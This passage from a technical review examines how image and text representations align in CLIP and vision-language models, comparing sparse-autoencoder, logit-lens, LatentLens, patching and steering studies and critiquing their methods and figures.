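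Matching the separate dictionaries more than doubles retrieval compared with any shared one. The drop from 6.1% to 4.7% is much less certain. The 4.7% figure varied by ±1.9 points over three runs, and the Iso-Energy loss slightly raised the score instead of lowering it in three of the seven settings that Lee and colleagues tried.

The advantage of separate dictionaries also depends on the setting. With 64 active atoms, the dictionary trained with the group-sparse loss ranked the right caption first slightly more often (11.8% against 11.2%). With a large OpenCLIP model, the matched dictionaries ranked it first 27.4% of the time and the Iso-Energy version 27.1%. On that model, the group-sparse dictionary classified ImageNet photos much more accurately (53.9% against 42.4%).

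All of these figures are low for a model as good at matching as CLIP. Lee and colleagues do not report how the original embeddings score on the same test. The closest figure is the 71% in the earlier table, for the same CLIP model on COCO, but that test had only 256 candidates and averaged the two directions, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference in the number of candidates is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 71% and 16%, so sparse codes probably lose much of CLIP's ability to match photos and captions.

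### Why the results conflict

Dhimoïla and colleagues turn each code back into an embedding before comparing photos with captions, while Lee and colleagues compare the codes directly. A perfect split dictionary would pass the first test and fail the second, because the rebuilt embeddings would be exact but the codes for a matching photo and caption would share no atoms. The unmatched dictionaries in the table come close to this, with the lowest reconstruction error and zero recall.

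The Iso-Energy loss was also used in different setups. Its inventors combined it with matching pursuit, whereas Lee and colleagues added it to a Top-K encoder with more active atoms and different training data. The type of encoder substantially changed the CLIP results above, so a failure in one setup is not good evidence about the other.

The definition of "bimodal" also varies. Dhimoïla and colleagues compute the modality score from squared activations and count an atom as bimodal if it scores between 0.05 and 0.95. An atom that is active equally often in both modalities but four times as strongly on images scores 0.94, so it counts as bimodal. Papadimitriou and colleagues' formula gives the same atom 0.80, which is closer to image-only (1) than to an even split (0.5). The difference may matter little in the aligned dictionaries, because most scores there lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

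There is still a factual disagreement about whether the difference between image and text directions is the same for every concept. In the invented example, subtracting the caption from the photo gives (0, 0, 1.2) for both dogs and boats, so a single offset per modality removes the difference. If the difference for baseball is not the same, that offset will not align its image and text directions.

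Lee and colleagues prove that any gap between matching embeddings implies at least one concept with two directions. But their model gives a photo and its caption exactly the same code, so even a constant offset counts as a concept with two directions, and the proof cannot establish whether the gap is more than that. Their measurements are better evidence. Each of the separate dictionaries has its own constant vector b₀, which could already absorb a common offset, and the distance of 0.42 is what remains afterward.

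Some of that distance may be noise from training, given how poorly rare atoms agree between runs. An experiment to settle the question would start by subtracting each modality's average and using the same encoder, number of atoms and sparsity throughout. It would then need three comparisons:

- Train two dictionaries on separate halves of the images and measure how far apart their matching atoms are. If two image atoms for baseball are also 0.42 apart, the distance between image and text needs no further explanation.
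- Collect the differences between image and text directions for many concepts. If a few common directions account for nearly all of them, shared atoms plus offsets are the better description. If each concept has its own difference, separate dictionaries are.
- Remove the image direction for baseball from the captions about baseball, and see whether they lose their match with baseball photos as much as when the caption's own direction is removed.

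The last test should use the original embeddings, because the others can't show whether CLIP's matching depends on the directions a dictionary finds.

### Regions instead of directions

Both sides assume that a concept has a direction with the same meaning everywhere in the space, at least within one modality. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, drop this assumption. Their method divides the space into 8,192 overlapping regions. Each has a centre μ and ten directions of its own, the columns of W, along which its members vary:

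$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \text{noise}$$

A direction that separates large dogs from small ones can then be absent from the region for boats. This approach suits curved representations, where one straight direction would fit only a small part. It loses some of the advantage of an SAE, because an input belongs mostly to one region, whereas an SAE can describe a dog on a boat with one atom for the dog and another for the boat.

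Kachko and colleagues applied LENS to hidden layers of two language models that take in image tokens, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They call a region mixed if neither images nor text makes up 80% of its members. LLaVA-1.5 had no mixed regions at layer 8, but it had 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen3-VL had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. One mixed region contained image patches and words about rockets, and another was about polar bears.

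Even the highest of these counts is under 6% of all regions, so the two modalities remain mostly separate in this description too. Regions do seem to capture something useful, since describing inputs by region in the deepest layer of Qwen3-VL tested raised the share of photos correctly matched to a picture of their written class name from 14.9% to 48.6%. But both inputs are images, so the gain is only weak evidence that a photo and a text token share a region. LENS has also not been tried on CLIP's final embeddings, where the dispute about atoms arose.

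## How image and text information meet inside language models

A language model that takes in images produces a vector for every token at every layer, not a single joint embedding. Researchers disagree about how deep in the model image tokens begin to resemble text, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how they interpret the vectors.

### Where the two inputs can mix

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine such models by joining existing vision encoders to existing language models. They trained only the projector, the small network between the two. The sole training objective was for the language model to predict captions correctly, which doesn't require an image token to resemble a word.

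Language models usually apply causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. LLaVA places the image before the question, so its image tokens cannot draw on the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. If a doctor shows such a model an X-ray and asks about an effusion, then starts a new conversation with the same X-ray and asks about a rib fracture, the vectors at the image positions are identical in every layer. The X-ray and the question can combine only at positions after the image.

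In such a model, the image positions hold image information in a space that text also uses. The later positions hold mixtures of image and text information that vary by word and layer.

### Decoding a hidden state into a word

A language model ends by multiplying its last hidden vector by an output matrix W, which gives one score for each vocabulary entry, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with a vector from an earlier layer:

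$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W\,h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here h is the hidden vector at position i and layer ℓ, and the word with the highest score is the reading.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs that each contained a large object. For each photograph, they found the layer at which the most object patches decoded to the object's name. On average, this was layer 25.7 out of 33, and 23.7% of the patches decoded to the name. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the averages were layer 25.1 out of 29 and 6.5%. *Encoded but Unused* gives a similar example from LLaVA, where the tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

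The percentages would be higher under a looser rule, because a patch counts only if it decodes to the dataset's label for the object. Some patches on a sweater did not count because they decoded to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", which describes the pattern. But choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises the percentages.

The logit lens also tends to return the word that should come next. When Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image of written text, it returned "potato" at the word "couch".

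A more basic problem is that early layers may not use the output directions at all. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "boat". At layer 5 the model represents a dog as (0, 2), whether it came from a photo or a word, and later layers turn this into (2, 0). The logit lens gives "boat" a probability of 88% at layer 5 and "dog" 88% at the end. Image and text would seem to align late, even though their representations already matched at layer 5.

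### Comparing image tokens with words in context

LatentLens avoids this problem by comparing image tokens with the hidden states of text:

1. Run the language model on 2.99 million short descriptions of photographs, and store the vectors of their words at eight layers.
2. Take an image token's vector from any layer and find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Return the words and the descriptions they came from. A patch showing a clock might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

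Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the five words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the marked area, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% with the logit lens and 32% when the tokens were compared with the model's input word vectors.

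The methods give more similar results near the output. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers of the nine purpose-built models, but it reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of those based on the language model OLMo.

Some of LatentLens's advantage may come from its word list, which is drawn from descriptions of photographs, whereas the logit lens uses a vocabulary full of word fragments and punctuation. A word like "wall" has a fair chance of fitting something in a photo, especially when matches elsewhere in the image also count. LatentLens still scored 58% in three models with only 0.1% of the stored vectors, which could mean that the method is robust or that the test is easy to pass. Human raters agreed substantially with GPT-5, but this is better evidence that GPT-5 applies the scoring rule well than that the rule itself is sound.

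The results also vary between models. Krojer and colleagues claim that most image tokens are interpretable in all the models they studied, but two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged only 33–35% interpretable tokens. Molmo-72B reached 78%, so size alone doesn't explain the low figures.

Their most useful finding concerns which layer the nearest text comes from. In a model built from OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, image tokens that had just entered the language model were mostly closest to text from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text came from layer 16 throughout. This is plausible, because the vision encoder has already processed the image, while a word enters with the same vector in every sentence and needs several layers to absorb its context. (The layer numbers are approximate, as the method stores text from only eight layers.)

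### Reading image tokens with features learned from text

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet as it processed text. Some of the resulting features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images, although the autoencoders' training data included none.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested at every layer whether image tokens use the same features as text. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to the frozen language model Gemma-2-2b-it with a linear projector, then applied public autoencoders, trained on text at each layer of Gemma, to the image tokens at the same layer. If a few text atoms can rebuild an image token accurately, the token presumably uses the same features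 as text. The reconstruction error, the number of active atoms and the match between the atoms' descriptions and the image all settled around layer 18 of 26.

The error measure does not adjust for the length of the vectors, and Neo and colleagues note that image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens. If a vector is three times as long and the autoencoder misses the same fraction of it, the squared error is nine times as large. Differences in length could therefore explain part of the early mismatch. This problem affects the match with the atoms' descriptions less.

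*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also found an early mismatch. It took autoencoders trained on a language model and trained them further on the model's multimodal version. Training on image tokens rotated their atoms more than training on text tokens did, especially in early layers.

Late alignment does not occur in every model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in Gemma too, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the image tokens did not fit the text atoms at any depth. When they added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, the image tokens fitted from the earliest layers in all the models, and the rate at which the strongest atoms matched the image's content more than tripled on average. The depth at which alignment appears therefore depends partly on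 how the projector is trained.

They also checked whether a reading describes the part of the image where it appears. In models based on Gemma-2-2B, they found the token that most activated each atom naming an object in the image. That token lay on the object 92.7% of the time with the DINOv2 encoder, but only 20.1% of the time with CLIP. A "cat" reading at one patch may therefore refer to a cat elsewhere in the image.

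### Drawing the image that matches a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction, from words to images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted it over 600 steps until its image tokens, after a similar subtraction, pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. The word's vector was the only information about Jupiter used to make the image, so a recognisable planet is good evidence that image and text representations match at that layer.

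At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities at any layer.

These figures need some discounting because GPT-5 was told the category, and without this hint only animals were reliably recognisable. No category had more than ten concepts, and a random guess among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Many of the images also showed the concept's name in writing instead of a picture of it, though Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. These images still show a match, but between text and pictures of text.

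In Gemma, recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account. A simpler test with photographs of apples and oranges found the same pattern, which suggests that the drop was not just a failure of the search for an image. In early and late layers, the vector for each fruit's name was closer to photographs of that fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, the vectors for both names were closer to white noise than to either fruit. InternVL 3 8B, which was tested on animals, had no such drop.

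### Does the method of reading explain the disagreement?

| | Image tokens compared with | Models | Where they match text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Output vocabulary | LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL-2B | Best around layer 26 of 33 and 25 of 29 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features from the same layer | CLIP with Gemma-2-2b-it | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Text in context, from eight layers | 15 models | From the input onwards |
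| Wybitul and colleagues | Single words from the same layer, averages subtracted | Gemma 3 4B | Layers 1 to 10, then weakly at 25 and 30 |

Differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement over the layer at which image tokens align with text. If an image token enters the model resembling text from layer 8 or 16, a dictionary built from layer-2 text will describe it badly. The fit improves at later layers, where the text representations have become similar to the image token's, which would put alignment near the layer 18 that Venhoff and colleagues found. The logit lens detects alignment even later because it works only once the vectors point along the output directions.

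Subtracting averages also matters because it removes whatever all image tokens have in common, which the autoencoder test leaves in. As with the modality gap in CLIP, an image token at layer 1 can represent the same subject as a word while differing from it in most other respects.

Differences in method cannot fully explain the differing results. Kravets and colleagues used one method and got different results for Gemma and LLaMA, and the middle-layer drop appeared in only one of two models. Running all four methods on the same model would separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Layer one of the language model is also not the first stage of image processing, since the image has already passed through the entire vision encoder.

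### A shared hub or neighbouring regions

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model's middle layers represent similar meanings in similar ways, whether the input is English, Chinese, computer code, images or sound. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has such a hub in the anterior temporal lobe. They also propose that the hub is organised around the model's dominant language. When Llama-3 reads Chinese, for example, the logit lens gives a higher probability to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself from layer 17 until layer 31.

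In a test of 1,000 captioned photographs, LLaVA's and Chameleon's hidden states for a picture were, on average, more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. A similar test on sounds and their labels succeeded in the audio model SALMONN. When LLaVA was given plain red, green, blue and black images, at best slightly more than 20% of the patches decoded to the right colour word, which is low for such easy images.

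The caption test only compares one caption with another, so a model can pass it even if its image and text states lie far apart. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with Kachko and colleagues' finding that fewer than 6% of the regions in two such models contained a real mixture of image and text tokens. The evidence supports a partly shared arrangement of meanings better than it supports a single place where the modalities merge.

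Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give a reason to expect image and text representations to stay only partly shared. They tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" on separately trained encoders. In text embeddings, the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time. In image embeddings, which averaged several pictures of each concept, the figure was below 45%. Linear maps preserve analogies, so no linear projector could map every concept exactly from one space to the other. An approximate map may still be good enough for many tasks, and the language model's layers could correct some of the error.

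### Atoms that respond to both modalities

Liao and colleagues trained autoencoders on image and text tokens together at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model then summarised what each atom responded to in images and in text, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. Most atoms responded to both modalities, but only about three in ten of those had consistent meanings across the two.

Their structured autoencoder is designed to improve this by matching atoms to the regions of an image. It groups patches that are close together and attend to one another, then adds two penalties to the loss. If each region has four patches, an atom active on all four patches of a region has a strength of √4 = 2 in that region. The first penalty squares each atom's total strength over all regions, so it is (2 + 2)² = 16 for one atom covering two regions and 2² + 2² = 8 for two atoms covering one region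 each. The second penalty adds up the strengths within a region, so it is 2 for one atom active on all four patches and 4 for four atoms active on one patch each. Together, the penalties favour a few atoms per region and different atoms for different regions.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms active for both modalities, ordinary | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
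| Atoms active for both modalities, structured | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Consistent share of those, ordinary | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Consistent share of those, structured | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Consistent share of all atoms, ordinary | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| Consistent share of all atoms, structured | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

The last two rows are products of the earlier ones. Liao and colleagues report that the structured version makes the atoms that serve both modalities slightly more consistent, but there are fewer of them. Atoms that mean the same thing in both modalities make up a smaller share of all atoms at three of the four layers.

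Single atoms can be inconsistent across pictures and text. One atom in the structured version responds to dogs with their tongues out in both, but another responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Someone who labelled the second atom from the pictures alone would misinterpret its activation on sentences about baseball.

### Do image tokens wait until the last layers?

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, suggest that early layers work mainly on the text and that the model uses the image in later layers. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, image tokens changed little between consecutive layers at first and more after layer 10. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change very little across layers. Such small changes are compatible with the logit lens results, because a vector can gain a small component along the output directions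 while the rest of it stays the same.

Shanbhag and colleagues tested how stable image tokens are by copying the tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The model's output probabilities barely changed (a divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same operation on text). They conclude that the image vectors change little or not at all. But the output would also barely change if the model had already retrieved the relevant image information by layer 15, which would mean that retrieval happens early rather than late.

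Their attention figures are also unclear. For most layers, the final token gave each image token a weight between 0.0002 and 0.0009 and each text token about 0.005. They interpreted this difference as reliance on text. But the image has 1,024 tokens, which at 0.0005 each receive 51% of the attention in total, while a ten-word question at 0.005 per word receives 5%. At the peak of 0.0013 that they report for layer 16, the image would receive 133% of the attention, so some of these numbers must be wrong.

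In Qwen2-VL, image tokens did not attend to text tokens at all. Shanbhag and colleagues interpret this as a lack of integration, but when the image comes before the text, a causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to text tokens.

When the 20 attention heads that attend most to the image were switched off, caption accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. "Process then retrieve" is still a hypothesis, because the results are mixed and each analysis used only 100 to 200 examples.

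### Readable information that the model may not use

No method of reading a hidden state can show whether the model uses the information it finds. Neo and colleagues found that some background tokens in a photograph of apples decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. When they removed the information in those tokens, the model's description stayed the same. They suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing.

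Krojer and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they did not study whether LatentLens's readings affect what a model does. Wu and colleagues did intervene on a model, Chameleon. They replaced the hidden states of a coloured patch with the vector for another colour's name, then asked the model about the colour.

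## Editing representations to test explanations

Wu and colleagues replaced a patch's hidden state with the vector for a colour word, which let them test whether the model uses that state. Reading the state alone cannot show this. If a direction means "dog" and the model uses it, adding the direction should make the model describe a dog, and deleting it should remove the dog from the description. Either way, the rest of the description should change little.

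### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes something from a hidden state. To delete a direction d of length 1 from a vector h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along d. Steering instead pushes h along d with a chosen strength α:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h-\langle h,d\rangle d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h+\alpha d$$

Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has the vector (0.8, 0.6), with "dog" on the first coordinate and "beach" on the second. Deleting the dog direction gives (0, 0.6), and steering towards it with α = 2 gives (2.8, 0.6). Researchers can also ablate a neuron, an atom or a whole attention head. Because zero is not always a neutral replacement, they often use the component's average value or its value on another input instead.

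Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, used it to carry a task from text to images:

1. Give the model five examples in text, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens", without naming the task.
2. Record the vector at the marker between the last question and its answer, in one layer.
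3. Start a new run with only a picture that represents another country.
4. Overwrite the vector at the same layer and the matching position with the recorded one, and let the model answer.

If the model now names the capital, the copied vector must have supplied the task, because nothing else in the second run specified it. The other tasks included currencies, the Latin names of animals and the colours of foods. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

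| | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Always the most common answer | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Text examples patched in as one vector | 32% | 31% | 51% |
| Picture examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |

A single patched vector works better than the full text examples, so the models evidently extract the task from text but often fail to apply it to a picture. The advantage over picture examples is less robust. In Idefics2 it comes entirely from naming young animals, where patching scores 62% and picture examples score 12%. On the other five tasks, patching averages 48% and picture examples average 49%.

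Vectors from a text-only model also worked. Idefics2 was built from the language model Mistral, and vectors recorded in Mistral gave 52% accuracy when used in Idefics2 on pictures. The task representation therefore needs no training on images to work on them.

### Changing atoms in a vision encoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) edited LLaVA's image tokens and observed the text it generated. They trained an SAE with 64 atoms per dimension on image tokens from layer 22 of CLIP's vision encoder, and inserted it between the vision encoder and the language model. For each edit, they set one atom to a fixed value in every image token, left the other atoms unchanged and rebuilt the tokens. They did not change the language model.

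They also proposed a monosemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar the images that activate an atom are. A separate encoder, DINOv2, compares every pair of images, and pairs that both activate the atom strongly count for more:

$$MS=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here ã is the atom's activation on an image, rescaled from 0 to 1, and s is the cosine similarity of two images. The published formula divides by the number of pairs rather than the total weight, but the reported scores, some as high as 1.00, make sense only if the divisor is the total weight. Suppose two parrot photos each have an activation of 1 and their similarity is 0.8, while a ruler photo has an activation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot photo. The score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45.

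The best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best atoms scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. The average atom scored only 0.03 to 0.23. In a study with 71 people, the majority picked the higher-scoring of two sets of images as more focused in 79% of cases, but in only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

The jump from 0.01 to 1.00 exaggerates the improvement. An original neuron takes both positive and negative values, and rescaling turns a middling value into about 0.5. Nearly every image then counts toward the score, so the score is close to the average similarity of random pairs, even if the neuron's strongest images all show parrots. The score also depends on the encoder used to compare images. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and the atoms 0.52 to 0.63. *Measuring Monosemanticity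 in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also finds this dependence to be strong, and finds that encoders whose embeddings all point in similar directions inflate the score.

The edits are better evidence that the atoms affect the model's output. When Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem, raising a "pencil" atom added attributes of pencils to the poem, and raising it further made the poem only about pencils. When they made the "knife" atom negative, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photo of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

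For a larger test, they asked for a one-word description and set a single atom to 100, repeating this for 1,000 atoms. They then measured the CLIP similarity between the word and the 16 images that most activated the atom:

| | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Random image and class name | 0.185 |
| White image, no steering | 0.212 |
| White image, steering | 0.259 |
| Correct image and class name | 0.283 |

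The gain is 48% of the range between the lowest and highest rows. Pach and colleagues understate it as about 22%, which is the relative increase from 0.212 to 0.259. With 1,000 ordinary photographs and ten atoms, the similarity rose about as much, from 0.211 to 0.263.

This test measures whether the intended concept appeared, but not how much else changed. One poem was left with nothing but pencils, which suggests that strong steering can remove the rest of what was requested. The baseline is also no steering, so the test doesn't show how well atoms from an untrained autoencoder would do.

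### Shared vectors and separate parts

A network can use different parts to produce the same vector for two versions of a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) built five tasks that each have an image version and a text version, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they searched Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that is enough to perform the task.

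Patching every part separately would take too many runs, so the study used attribution patching, which estimates a part's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between two prompts by the answer's sensitivity to that activation. The study then kept enough of the highest-scoring parts for the circuit to reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

Suppose the right answer to one prompt is 2 and the right answer to another is 3. On the first prompt, the full model gives "2" a score 4 points higher than "3". Replacing every activation with its value from the second prompt makes the score for "3" higher by 4 points. If only the circuit keeps its original activations and "2" scores higher by 2.4 points, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.8.

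The circuits for images and text had only 18% of their parts in common on average, after a correction for chance. Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the parts were interchangeable. For example, they ran the text task with the text circuit's parts at the question replaced by those from the image circuit:

| Position in the prompt | Shared parts | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
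| The image or list | Almost none | No better than with random parts |
| The question | 12% | Stays high |
| The last token | 38% | Stays high |

The two patching studies agree more than their titles suggest. Luo and colleagues found that vectors near the end of the prompt group by task, while the earlier image and text vectors remain separate. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that models process the image or list in modality-specific ways, and that later processing is functionally similar across modalities. Different heads and neurons can produce outputs that sum to the same vector, so a shared task vector is compatible with mostly separate circuits. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown a shared task vector and mostly separate circuits in the same model.

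Nikankin and colleagues then used patching to test why models do worse on the image versions. Image tokens become more similar to the matching text in later layers, but by then the tokens that follow have taken information from them. If this delay causes the errors, copying late image vectors into early layers should help. This patch raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

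About a quarter of the total gain came from one of the 15 combinations of model and task, a 17.8-point improvement for Pixtral on sentiment. Recall of facts about pictured people and landmarks improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The researchers also chose the best pair of layers from many candidates, and the procedure gives the image extra processing, so some of the improvement might have other causes. To check this, they applied the same procedure to text prompts, and the gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. This supports the delay as one cause, although the late vectors may also differ from the early ones in useful ways unrelated to their similarity to text.

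### Random networks and random dictionaries

Edits like those of Pach and colleagues are more informative if SAE atoms are real units of the model's computation. A common argument that they are real units is that they are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, had a language model describe what activated each atom, and measured how well each description picked out the words that activated the atom.

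In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. An atom can therefore be easy to describe without representing anything the network learned.

They also found a difference that did not show up in the scores. Atoms from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words at every depth. In the trained networks, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which would be consistent with more abstract features. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on a multimodal model with random weights. It would be worth doing because photographs also have structure that a random encoder might preserve.

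Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. One of their tests was an edit. It takes a sentence about Paris and swaps in some of the atom activations for Tokyo. A good edit changes the country to Japan but leaves the language as French. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
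|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atom directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Atom directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different types of SAE.)

The second row is weaker evidence against the trained SAE than it seems, because an atom can learn a lot and still count as "near" its start, which only requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Within that limit, an atom that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The last two rows are a cleaner test, and the trained SAE does clearly better on them.

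Still, a score of about 0.6 with fixed random directions is high enough to cast doubt on the test. The procedure learns which of 73,728 atoms to swap, so it can find a useful combination even if no single atom means anything. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

In a related check on CLIP, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. The average MS score hardly distinguished the three, which gives the sceptics some support, but a second test provided evidence against their view. The researchers made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped, and checked whether the atoms matched to "striped" switched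 on and those matched to "solid" switched off. Trained SAEs did much better than the untrained SAE and the random activations, which both scored near zero.

Trained atoms therefore capture something that random ones do not. Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test, even when their atoms matched the human labels better. Pach and colleagues steered with a dictionary of 64 atoms per dimension, far more than Klotz and colleagues tested, so its atoms may respond less cleanly to changes in a picture.

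### Linear probes and the missing remainder

A hospital that already has X-rays labelled for effusion can train a linear probe to detect it without using an SAE. Klotz and colleagues trained probes on CLIP embeddings for bird attributes and everyday objects, and the probes matched human labels much better than any of their SAEs did. The probes had the advantage of learning from the labels, but that is also why someone looking for a known concept should prefer a probe. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

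*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probing with SAEs in language models, and Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering language models. An earlier paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argues that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. That defence is reasonable if researchers choose the features on one set of inputs and test them on another.

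SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), an SAE explained 73% of the variance in CLIP's activations. Pach and colleagues, also studying CLIP, found that the explained share rose from 31.3% with one active atom to 74.9% with 50. The unexplained remainder can distort the results of an ablation. If it also contains information about dogs, the model may still recognise a dog after the researcher deletes the "dog" atom. If the researcher discards the remainder when rebuilding the activation, the output may change for reasons unrelated to dogs.

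Researchers can avoid the second problem by applying only the change that the edit causes. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Beyond Interpretability*, where they steered CLIP by amplifying the active atoms and decoding the resulting change into a steering vector. They also found that the features most important for reconstruction aren't necessarily the most useful for prediction, so researchers can't tell how much the remainder matters from its size alone.

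An ablation may also depend on the particular SAE, since many atoms change when researchers retrain it with a different random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines whether ablations carry over from one seed to another. Repeating an important edit with a second SAE is a sensible precaution.

### From a successful edit to an explanation

A successful edit proves that changing a particular state in a particular way changes the output on the inputs tested, but not that the model normally uses that state. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden vector is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on real photos, so the model recognizes real dogs in some other way, even though setting this coordinate to any positive value would make it answer "dog".

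The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates dogs from cats perfectly. Copying the dog photo's value along this direction into the cat photo's vector changes that vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "dog". Both tests succeed even though the direction combines a coordinate that the model ignores with one that never varies on real photos. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal this, because copying the dog's value of either one doesn't change the answer.

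Strong steering carries a similar risk, because a large α can push the state far beyond anything a real image produces. Keeping edits within the range of natural activations helps, as does comparing them with random edits of the same size. An ablation that has no effect is also inconclusive, because another part of the network may perform the same function. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues swapped suggest that such redundancy is common.

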